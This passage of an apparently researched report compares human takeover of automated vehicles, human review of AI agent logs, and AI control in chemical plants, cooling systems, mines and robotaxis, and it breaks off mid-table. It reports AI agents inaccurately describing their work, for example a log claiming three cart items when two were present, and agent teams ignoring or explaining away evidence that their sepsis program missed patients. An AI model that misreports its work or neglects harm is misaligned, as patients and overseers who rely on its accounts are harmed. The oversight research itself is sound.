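A driver who gets one request after months of quiet driving would probably take longer than 2.72 seconds to respond. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, and people were about a second faster the second time. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. But only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers in a simulator may feel less urgency because they can't get hurt. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds.

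Neither average can show how often a handover would end in a crash, because that depends on the slowest drivers, including any who have fallen asleep.

### From touching the controls to driving well

Researchers disagree on when a takeover is complete. The international definition ends the takeover time at "the start of manual driving", and Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, found that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, and others until the driver first steers or brakes deliberately. The time to touch the controls hardly changes between traffic situations, probably because it is close to a reflex. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel is therefore a poor way to tell whether the driver understands the situation.

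Situation awareness is harder to time because no single movement marks when it returns. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers still had low awareness with that much time, and another which concluded that 7 seconds may be too short for most drivers in real conditions.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which drivers needed eight to ten seconds after taking over to bring their steering and speed back to a stable level. Heart rate and skin conductance, which reflect stress and effort, took longer to settle.

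At 36 km/h, the haul truck covers 10 metres per second. If its standby operator responds like an average driver in these experiments, the truck travels 27 metres before the operator brakes or steers, and another 80 to 100 metres before the operator is driving steadily. The two distances come from different experiments, so their sum is only a rough guide.

To estimate how much time a vehicle should allow for a takeover, Liang and colleagues took the time budgets that earlier studies recommended, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and subtracted the takeover times. The average remainder was 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Too long a budget can also cause trouble, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the vehicle predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This would help with differences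 between people. *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities, found that working memory was the main predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision. But a vehicle can only estimate such abilities indirectly, and the prediction would have to be right for slow drivers.

A takeover request helps only if it comes early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports track tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes. The request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the lane departure in one car and 0.47 seconds before it in the other. Hardly any driver could respond in that time. A driver required to watch the road could have prevented the departure only by doing so, and a system that lets its driver stop watching could not safely give so little warning.

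### What people do while they watch

Drivers using partial automation must keep watching, as must operators at several industrial levels called "conditional". Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies comparing partial automation with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. They excluded Level 3 systems, partly because they found only one study comparing them with manual driving on real roads.

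Mental workload was about the same in both modes, with a standardised difference of 0.04, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on (0.51). They also spent somewhat more time on side tasks such as texting (0.28), but that result came mainly from three simulator samples, in which the effect was 0.76. In seven samples from real roads, the effect was 0.11 and not statistically significant.

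The gaze result is the most reliable of these, because Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the data on workload and side tasks but not in the data on gaze. The workload result also combines measures that disagree. When drivers had a side task in both modes, they rated driving by hand as harder, but their reaction times to a test signal suggested slightly more load with the automation on. Slow reactions can also come from boredom, so the reaction-time finding is hard to interpret.

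An operator supervising closed-loop control in a plant has a similar job to these drivers, since both watch a system work and must step in without a prompt. The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect that such supervision is not restful and that operators' attention will wander, but it can't predict how much they would miss. A driver who looks away from the road is usually neglecting the task, but an operator who looks away from one display may be reading another or filling in a work permit. Operators also have alarms and colleagues, and many plant faults develop over minutes. The gap between simulator and road results is probably the most useful finding for a plant engineer, because it suggests that people may take up side tasks more readily in a simulator than at work.

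### Checking what an agent has done

An AI agent usually leaves a log of its plan, actions and reasons, which the user can read before accepting the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors with such logs. Its three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. The agent worked in a web browser through Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

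In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Participant and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two.

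Participants found the logs long and repetitive, so the researchers next tried three kinds of summary on finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's overall approach looked reasonable.

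The last study compared the ordinary log with a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the log. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
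| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new display but did not catch more of them. They also became more confident, especially when they were wrong. With only 12 participants, the uncertainty is large, and the rise in confidence after a missed error is only just distinguishable from chance. The green ticks beside the requirements may have raised confidence. The researchers had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own log, so any requirement wrongly logged as met was shown with a tick.

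The catch rate of 13 in 24, or 54%, is below the roughly 63% that made checking everything the cheapest option in the invoice example. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the researchers deliberately chose answers that nobody could verify from a single screenshot. But the participants had nothing else to do and spent nearly four minutes on each answer, and half the answers contained an error. Several participants said they would not make this effort in everyday work. The agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have overtaken. A better model makes fewer errors, but rarer errors are usually harder for people to notice.

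### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people get worse at checking AI agents the more they do it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Users have to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and anticipating harm, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than they can read them. After many requests for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it has passed its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

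Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI training. Developers often train their systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make later checking even harder.

The evidence is stronger for some steps in this position paper's argument than for others. Experiments show that people accept wrong suggestions from automated aids, that seeing a suggestion first biases their own judgement, and that they lose situation awareness when a system does the work. Most of the experiments described so far used automation other than AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. The claim about shortcuts rests on research on experienced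 developers who use coding agents, and the claim about boredom rests on users' own accounts.

Approval fatigue is plausible, but neither the paper nor the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measure it. The sessions in those studies lasted an hour and involved only a few tasks. They show that alert people miss errors, but they do not show whether people miss more errors as the number of approvals grows. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

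They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they point out, returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference may make agents harder to supervise, but it isn't evidence that people get worse at supervising them over time. Some users may well improve as they learn where a particular agent tends to fail.

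One proposed remedy is for a company to plant known errors in an agent's output and record how many the reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift, and again months later. This measures the catch rate directly and could show whether it changes over time. Approval rates in real use don't measure it, because a high rate may mean that the reviewer is tired or that the agent is good. Other proposals include having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and making people do the task without the agent at regular intervals.

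### When agents share the work

If people can't check every step, a company might have agents check each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents takes as much care over safety as one agent working alone. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers ran the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

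In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

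Teams gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on a different task.

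Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Every programmer had one module to write. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, and when they saw that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The table shows how much several arrangements improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of that improvement disappears after controlling statistically for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

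| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught than by the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 62% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points, not significant | 74% |

The safety lead was one programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious, though it did not make them test more. Only using both together was reliable across models on the sepsis task, and on the news task one model still fell 8 points short with both.

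Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety also failed, as did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead helped the one model with a clear gap.

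The explanation is less certain than the remedies. On the news task, testing, finding and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model classified their behaviour. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. Srinivasan and colleagues judged each remedy by whether it brought a team back to about the level of a single agent, and that level may not be safe enough.

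### Handover and review compared

A driver who takes over has only the few seconds the vehicle allows, and this pressure leads to abrupt steering. A reviewer checking an AI agent's answers can usually finish reading, but unchecked answers accumulate. At the pace of the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person working without a break could check about 16 answers an hour, and an agent can easily produce more. The backlog leads reviewers to approve answers without reading much of them. More staff would help with the backlog, but a second person in the cab would not make the driver respond faster.

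Nobody can undo a collision, so a moving machine must either give a person plenty of time to take over or be able to reach a safe state by itself. Many of an AI agent's steps are reversible. For example, a wrong price in a report does no harm if the reviewer corrects it before anyone uses the report. But if the agent sends a payment or deletes a file, a review afterwards can only establish what went wrong. Magentic-UI therefore asks for approval before any irreversible action, which works only if it correctly identifies those actions.

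Takeover experiments mostly test machines that detect when they need help and request it. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a request, and in those the driver could still see an event such as a braking car. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a truck that classifies a rock as dust and drives on. A person reviewing an agent's work looks at it whether or not the agent has detected a problem, so review can catch errors that the agent missed. However, the reviewer often has only the agent's own account to go on, as with the pizza order.

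Some industrial tasks combine the difficulties of taking over from a system and checking an agent's work. Suppose an agent in a control room proposes a new valve setting while the pressure in a tank is rising. The operator has to review the agent's reasoning, as when checking a finished report, but has a deadline, as when taking over a vehicle. If the log takes four minutes to read and the pressure will reach its limit in two, the plant needs a controller that can hold the pressure steady in the meantime, or an interlock that releases it.

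## Plant trials of AI in direct control

Chemical plants had automatic controllers and safety interlocks long before they had AI. The usual type, a PID controller, compares one measurement, such as a temperature, with its target and moves a valve to reduce the difference. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate targets for PID controllers. Operators set the remaining valves by hand, often because the weather or the raw material changes in ways that neither method handles well. Since 2022, companies have put AI in closed-loop control of part of at least two plants. Google did the same with data-centre cooling a few years earlier.

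### Two valves on a butadiene column

The most fully described case in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady, because swings can spoil the product, while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

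Operators adjusted two valves on the column about every 15 minutes, around the clock, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from Yokogawa, which supplied the AI. The production team had tried and failed to automate the valves with the plant's control system and APC, as its members recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. ENEOS Materials chose the column because of that failure. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager there, told a Yokogawa users' conference in 2026 that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well.

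The new controller used *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody has to tell it which valve setting is right. For a column like this one, a much simplified reward might be

reward = −(distance from the target level) − *w* × (steam used)

where *w* sets how much saving steam counts. If engineers set *w* too high, the program can score well by saving steam while the level drifts. If they set it too low, the program holds the level and wastes steam. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, called the design of the reward "the key to reinforcement learning" in an announcement by Yokogawa (2023). The algorithm's name is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP.

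### From advice to direct control

Yokogawa's controller learned by trial and error on a simulator, where its mistakes could not affect the plant. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports about 30 learning trials, which is very few for reinforcement learning. Engineers then checked the trained controller against live data and records of past operation, including periods when something went wrong. Yokogawa (2022) also lists a less formal test, whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. The engineers resumed training if they could not explain the controller's behaviour or see a clear energy benefit.

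For the next six months, the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This stage could show how the real column responded to settings nobody had tried, while operators could still refuse any that looked dangerous. Past data couldn't show this because they contain only the settings that operators chose, and a simulator's predictions may be wrong.

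Finally, the controller moved the valves itself. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the controller's settings, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control. The companies had also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

The closed-loop test ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa's wording at the time was slightly weaker: "basically, no human intervention was required".

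The operators were less relaxed than this suggests. One member of the production team remembers several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar setting is an improvement or a mistake until the column responds. The calls suggest that some operators did not feel free to stop the AI on their own judgement. Making a phone call first does little harm on a slow process, but a plant that relies on operators to stop the AI quickly should tell them that they don't need permission.

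ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Sakura reports that by 2026 it had run for more than four years without model-related problems. This is a good record, but it comes from only one column. By the rule of three, a standard statistical rule for events not yet observed, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as three in four years.

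Yokogawa has given slightly different accounts of how much attention the model needed. In its 2023 announcement, it reported that the same model remained in use after ENEOS Materials modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, citing this as evidence of robustness. In a later customer story, it described a new, more stable version that started work after a shutdown in April 2022. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. The difference matters to buyers because it determines whether they have to go through the checks and the advice phase only once or repeat them after major maintenance.

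The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the production team would like to reach 2%. If a new version fails, the team can go back to the current one. If the AI has to stop, operators must set the two valves by hand, as they did before 2022. Operators say they learn new techniques from watching the controller, but watching doesn't give them practice at setting the valves, so Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies here.

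### Several controllers at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger use of FKDPP, at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated controllers run the plant's acid gas removal unit. Such a unit washes natural gas with amine, a liquid that absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, then heats the amine with steam to drive off these gases so that the amine can be reused. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* calls it one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive sections of a gas plant.

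The controllers have to coordinate because the parts of the unit affect each other. For example, pumping less amine saves steam but leaves less amine to clean the gas. Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions. It introduced the controllers in three phases, optimising one section after another until they controlled the core process.

Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports initial results of 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions. The announcement doesn't give the baseline period or say whether the figures were adjusted for the weather or the amount of gas. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) noted that the companies were still carrying out a detailed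 evaluation.

They do not appear to have published that evaluation by early December 2026. Waters (2026), in *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled autonomous technologies at ADIPEC*, describes the company's exhibit at an energy conference that November but gives no new results from Fadhili. Arab News (2026) gives a figure for the value of AI across all of Aramco, which can't be used to work out its value at one gas-cleaning unit.

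Suppliers are releasing AI control products without waiting for such evaluations. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would be a standard part of its main plant control system from 19 November 2026. Its competitor Honeywell has a system intended to run a whole control room autonomously. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reported the system's launch for Borouge International, a plastics producer, in June.

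### Google's data centres

AI control is easier to study in cooling systems than in most chemical processes, because cooling systems usually run on automatic rules already. Researchers can compare the AI with those rules, and the rules can take over if the AI fails.

In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that other researchers later criticised that figure because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

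Google then let the AI apply its settings directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators prompted the change. They had learned useful practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of different combinations of settings, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety limits. It discarded settings whose effects it was uncertain about. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a sudden change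 in cooling. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time.

Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data. They had no comparison group, so other changes at the data centres could explain some of the improvement. It is also unclear whether the baseline includes the period when operators were already following AI advice.

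The 40% saving from advice and the 30% saving from direct control come from different comparisons, so they are not evidence that advice works better. Google also restricted the direct controller to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety.

### Alternate days in two buildings

A later project by Google, DeepMind (its AI laboratory) and Trane, a maker of building equipment, provided a better test. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university campus and at a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each site had a chiller plant, which cools water for the air conditioning and releases the heat outdoors through cooling towers. Trane's fixed rules normally set each plant's temperatures and flows and switched its equipment on and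 off.

The AI, called BCOOLER, and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days for three months at each site, so both faced similar weather and similar numbers of people in the buildings. The researchers ignored the first two hours after every switch, when the previous controller's choices could still affect the result. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared only hours in the same group.

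BCOOLER used 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controls at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. These savings are more convincing than the larger ones from Google's data centres, partly because Trane had tuned its rules before the trial. A typical plant with untuned rules might save more.

The AI's advantage was greatest in cool weather and at low load, because equipment running near full capacity leaves few control choices. The average saving therefore depends on the climate. If the AI saved 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones, the average hourly saving would be 11% at a site with mild weather 60% of the time, but 7% at a site with mild weather 20% of the time. Both trials took place as the seasons changed, so they covered a range of temperatures but not a full year.

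Some of the savings came from a trade-off that the fixed rules did not account for. BCOOLER sometimes ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which increased the towers' power use but reduced the chillers' power use by more.

BCOOLER's safeguards worked much like those in Google's data centres. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits. It predicted the effect of each and discarded any that seemed likely to break one of 24 further limits on measurements such as water temperatures. Occasionally it tried a combination whose effect was uncertain, to learn from the result. If no safe combination remained, it returned control to Trane's rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes.

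Because predictions can be wrong, BCOOLER sometimes broke the limits on measurements, about as often as Trane's rules did. Some limits were too tight. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Their limits sometimes contradicted each other, which left the AI with no setting to choose.

The researchers also found sensors that were stuck at one value or used the wrong units. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but engineers found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that the building's control system had ejected it. An early version of the AI had a flaw that its accuracy scores did not reveal. It had learned from records in which Trane's rules nearly always chose the same settings, so it predicted energy use well without taking the settings into account and could not tell a good setting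 from a bad one. Engineers discovered this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the prediction with what they knew about chillers.

BCOOLER also retrained itself every day on new data. An advice phase like the one at Yokkaichi gives operators experience with one version of a model, but the version running a month later may behave differently, so more of the protection has to come from limits outside the model.

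### Cooling since 2022

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accepts the building trials as evidence that reinforcement learning works in commercial cooling, but describes them as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It excludes Google's data centres because no public primary source establishes that their controller used reinforcement learning rather than another kind of predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to their own, so the dispute may be mostly about terminology.

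*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reports energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre. Their controller learned from recorded data, without experimenting on the equipment first. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, mentions low double-digit percentage cuts in cooling costs compared with manually configured settings. According to the review, researchers who build accurate forecasts of energy use or computing load rarely measure how much energy the forecasts save.

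### Autonomous control in a staffed plant

Yokogawa calls FKDPP autonomous because it works out a control method by itself and can handle new situations "to a certain extent". The term describes what the program can do in one process, not how many people work at the site. At Yokkaichi, the AI took over two valves, but operators still monitored the column, and the rest of the plant kept its existing controls and staff.

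Each system's autonomy level depends mostly on what happens when the AI reaches its limit. The table gives the closest level for each system, based on the published designs.

| System | Who applies the settings? | What is the fallback? | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, advice phase | Operators | Operators | Below conditional |
| Yokkaichi, closed loop | AI | Operators, with separate interlocks | Conditional, for two valves |
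| Fadhili | AI | Apparently operators, with separate safety functions | Conditional, for one unit |
| Google, 2016 | Operators | Operators | Below conditional |
| Google, 2018 | AI | Neutral state, then automatic rules | High, for cooling |
| Building trials | AI | Automatic rules | High, for chiller plants |

The cooling systems rate higher than the chemical ones, although their AI is not obviously more capable. They already had rules that could run the equipment safely, so returning control to those rules only uses some extra energy. The Yokkaichi column had no such rules for its two valves, which is why ENEOS Materials wanted AI there. A plant without such rules has no automatic controller to fall back on, but a Yokogawa representative quoted in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) presents their absence as an advantage because FKDPP lets a plant "leapfrog the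 automation stage".

The building trials were less autonomous in practice than a rating of "high" suggests. The system is designed to return control automatically when the AI finds no safe setting, but a false sensor reading can make an unsafe setting look safe. Engineers watched for such errors throughout the trials, and in a building without them the errors might go unnoticed.

### Better control or fewer people?

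The developers or their customers measured all the savings at Yokkaichi, at Fadhili, in Google's data centres and in the two buildings. This makes the choice of baseline important, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The building trials have the best baseline. Automatic rules ran the chillers on the days without AI, so the 9% and 13% savings must come from better control rather than from removing an operator's work. The other cases leave open which of the two produced the savings.

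The 40% steam saving over manual control at Yokkaichi could come from better settings, more frequent adjustments or moving both valves at once, which operators say a person cannot do. Data from the advice phase, when operators entered the AI's settings, could help to separate these causes. For example, if the column used 100 units of steam under manual control, 70 in the advice phase and 60 in closed loop, better settings would account for 30 units of the saving and direct control for the other 10. ENEOS Materials presumably has the real figures, but the published comparison is only with manual control.

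The best evidence that direct control adds something is what Google's operators said about the work of following the AI's advice. If settings changed every five minutes, operators would have to enter them up to 288 times a day. If following all the advice would save 12%, but operators had time to follow only half of it, the saving might be only 6%. Direct control could then double the saving without any improvement in the AI.

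The 40% also applies only to the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", according to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement. If that were a tenth of all the steam in the butadiene unit, for example, the unit's total use would fall by 4%. Because ENEOS Materials picked a job that ordinary controllers could not do, the result is a poor basis for predicting gains on valves that PID already handles well.

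None of the companies reports employing fewer operators as a result. At Yokkaichi, the AI relieved operators of a tedious and stressful task, which is a benefit but doesn't reduce the wage bill unless the shift can run with fewer people. The project took a year and a half to automate two valves. The building trials also needed a lot of expert work, and Luo and colleagues concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked.

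For a smaller site, that work could cost more than the energy it saves. A chiller plant that uses $500,000 worth of electricity a year would save $45,000 at 9%, less than the annual cost of one engineer in many countries. The work would cost less per site if later installations went faster. Luo and colleagues saw some sign of this when a checklist of data faults from the first building made the checks at the second much quicker.

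## Records of driverless trucks, trains and taxis

The building trials lasted three months at each site. Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks since 2008 and Waymo has offered driverless taxi rides to the public since 2020, so their records include rare events that a short trial would miss. Most of these fleets have high autonomy. Their operators run them as businesses and chose where to run them, which makes it difficult to compare them fairly with human drivers.

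### Haul trucks

The number of driverless haul trucks in surface mines has more than doubled since 2023. S&P Global (2023) put the number at nearly 1,600 in May of that year, including 975 in Australia. By July 2025, four countries alone had 3,666, according to figures from the research company GlobalData published in Mining Technology. China had 2,090, up from 562 a year earlier, followed by Australia with 1,024, Canada with 344 and Chile with 208. The largest fleets belonged to China Energy (509 trucks), Guanghui Energy (420), BHP (360) and Rio Tinto (305).

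These counts are rough. GlobalData's figure for Australia fell from 975 in 2023 to 927 in 2024, even though mines there were still adding trucks. Pitts, who writes for a mining magazine, says Rio Tinto has only "more than 130" in the Pilbara, its main iron ore region.

Caterpillar reported in *Milestone* that its driverless trucks had "safely traveled" nearly 200 million km since 2013 and moved more than 5 billion tonnes. "Safely" is the supplier's own description, and a useful injury record would compare injuries per hour worked at the same mines before and after the trucks became driverless. The evidence of commercial value is stronger. Fortescue, one of the first two customers for the trucks in 2013, extended its agreement in March 2026 (Caterpillar, 2026), so after 13 years' experience it presumably finds them profitable.

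Driverless trucks can save a mine money by cutting labour costs and working more hours. For example, a crewed truck that hauls for 6,000 hours a year might cost $1.5 million a year to own, $200 an hour to fuel and maintain, and $100 an hour to crew, or $550 an hour in total. A driverless truck needs no meal breaks or shift changes, so it might work 6,600 hours. If remote staff, software and mapping cost $60 an hour in place of the crew, the total falls 11%, to about $487 an hour. Of the $63 saved, $40 comes from replacing the crew and $23 from the extra hours. The mine saves the $23 only if its shovels and crusher can handle the extra ore.

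A mine can also shape the operating domain to suit the trucks. It can fence off the haul roads, admit only trained staff in vehicles that broadcast their position, and update the map whenever a blast or a digger changes the ground. The trucks then rarely meet a pedestrian or an unknown vehicle. Skillings, a mining magazine, notes that companies have to redesign road geometry, intersections, maintenance access and blasting procedures around the trucks. These changes make it hard to tell how much the software contributes to safety. If injuries fall after a mine closes its haul roads to light vehicles and rebuilds its junctions, part of the drop might have happened even with drivers still in the cabs.

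The labour saving is also smaller than the wages of the drivers replaced, because driverless trucks need support staff. The copper producer Freeport-McMoRan, which converted a fleet of 33 trucks at its Bagdad mine in Arizona, had moved 217 drivers to other roles by mid-September 2025. Some now operate shovels, but others support the autonomous system or work in information technology. Skillings expects driverless haulage to increase demand for technicians, dispatchers and control-room operators.

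### Unattended metros

Metro trains at grade 4 run with no staff on board. The public transport association UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger counted 1,686 km of such lines in 2023, according to Rollingstock World. These lines made up only 9% of the length of the world's metros. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) had already mapped them in about 40 cities. About 50 projects under way should add 1,751 km by 2030, bringing the total to more than 3,400 km. Riyadh has the longest driverless network, at 176 km, according to Gulf News' *List* of the top 15.

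The growth in unattended track shows that cities consider driverless trains worth buying, but track length doesn't measure how many staff they save. A line without drivers still needs controllers, station staff and people who can reach a stuck train. If an operator removes 200 drivers but hires 60 roving staff and 10 controllers, it employs 130 fewer people. Planners should therefore compare staff per train-kilometre over the whole line, including the control room.

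Punctuality and safety are also hard to compare, because a new unattended line has new trains, new track and often doors along the platform edge. The doors stop people falling onto the track whether or not the train has a driver, and new signals would make a staffed line more punctual too. Comparing the same line before and after conversion is better, but the operator usually replaces the signals at the same time. According to Railway Pro's *Study*, an article on driverless metros, conversion also changes jobs, the organisation of work and the relationship with passengers.

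### Waymo's crash comparison

Robotaxis share the road with everyone else, so their operators can't prevent unusual situations by restricting who uses it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes the most detailed record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

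The comparison needs crash counts and miles driven for both Waymo's taxis and human drivers. Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file under the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The human crash counts come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. About 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo counts every 68 reported injury crashes as 100. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

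The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals here are calculated from the counts as if the human rate were exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
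|---|---|---|---|---|
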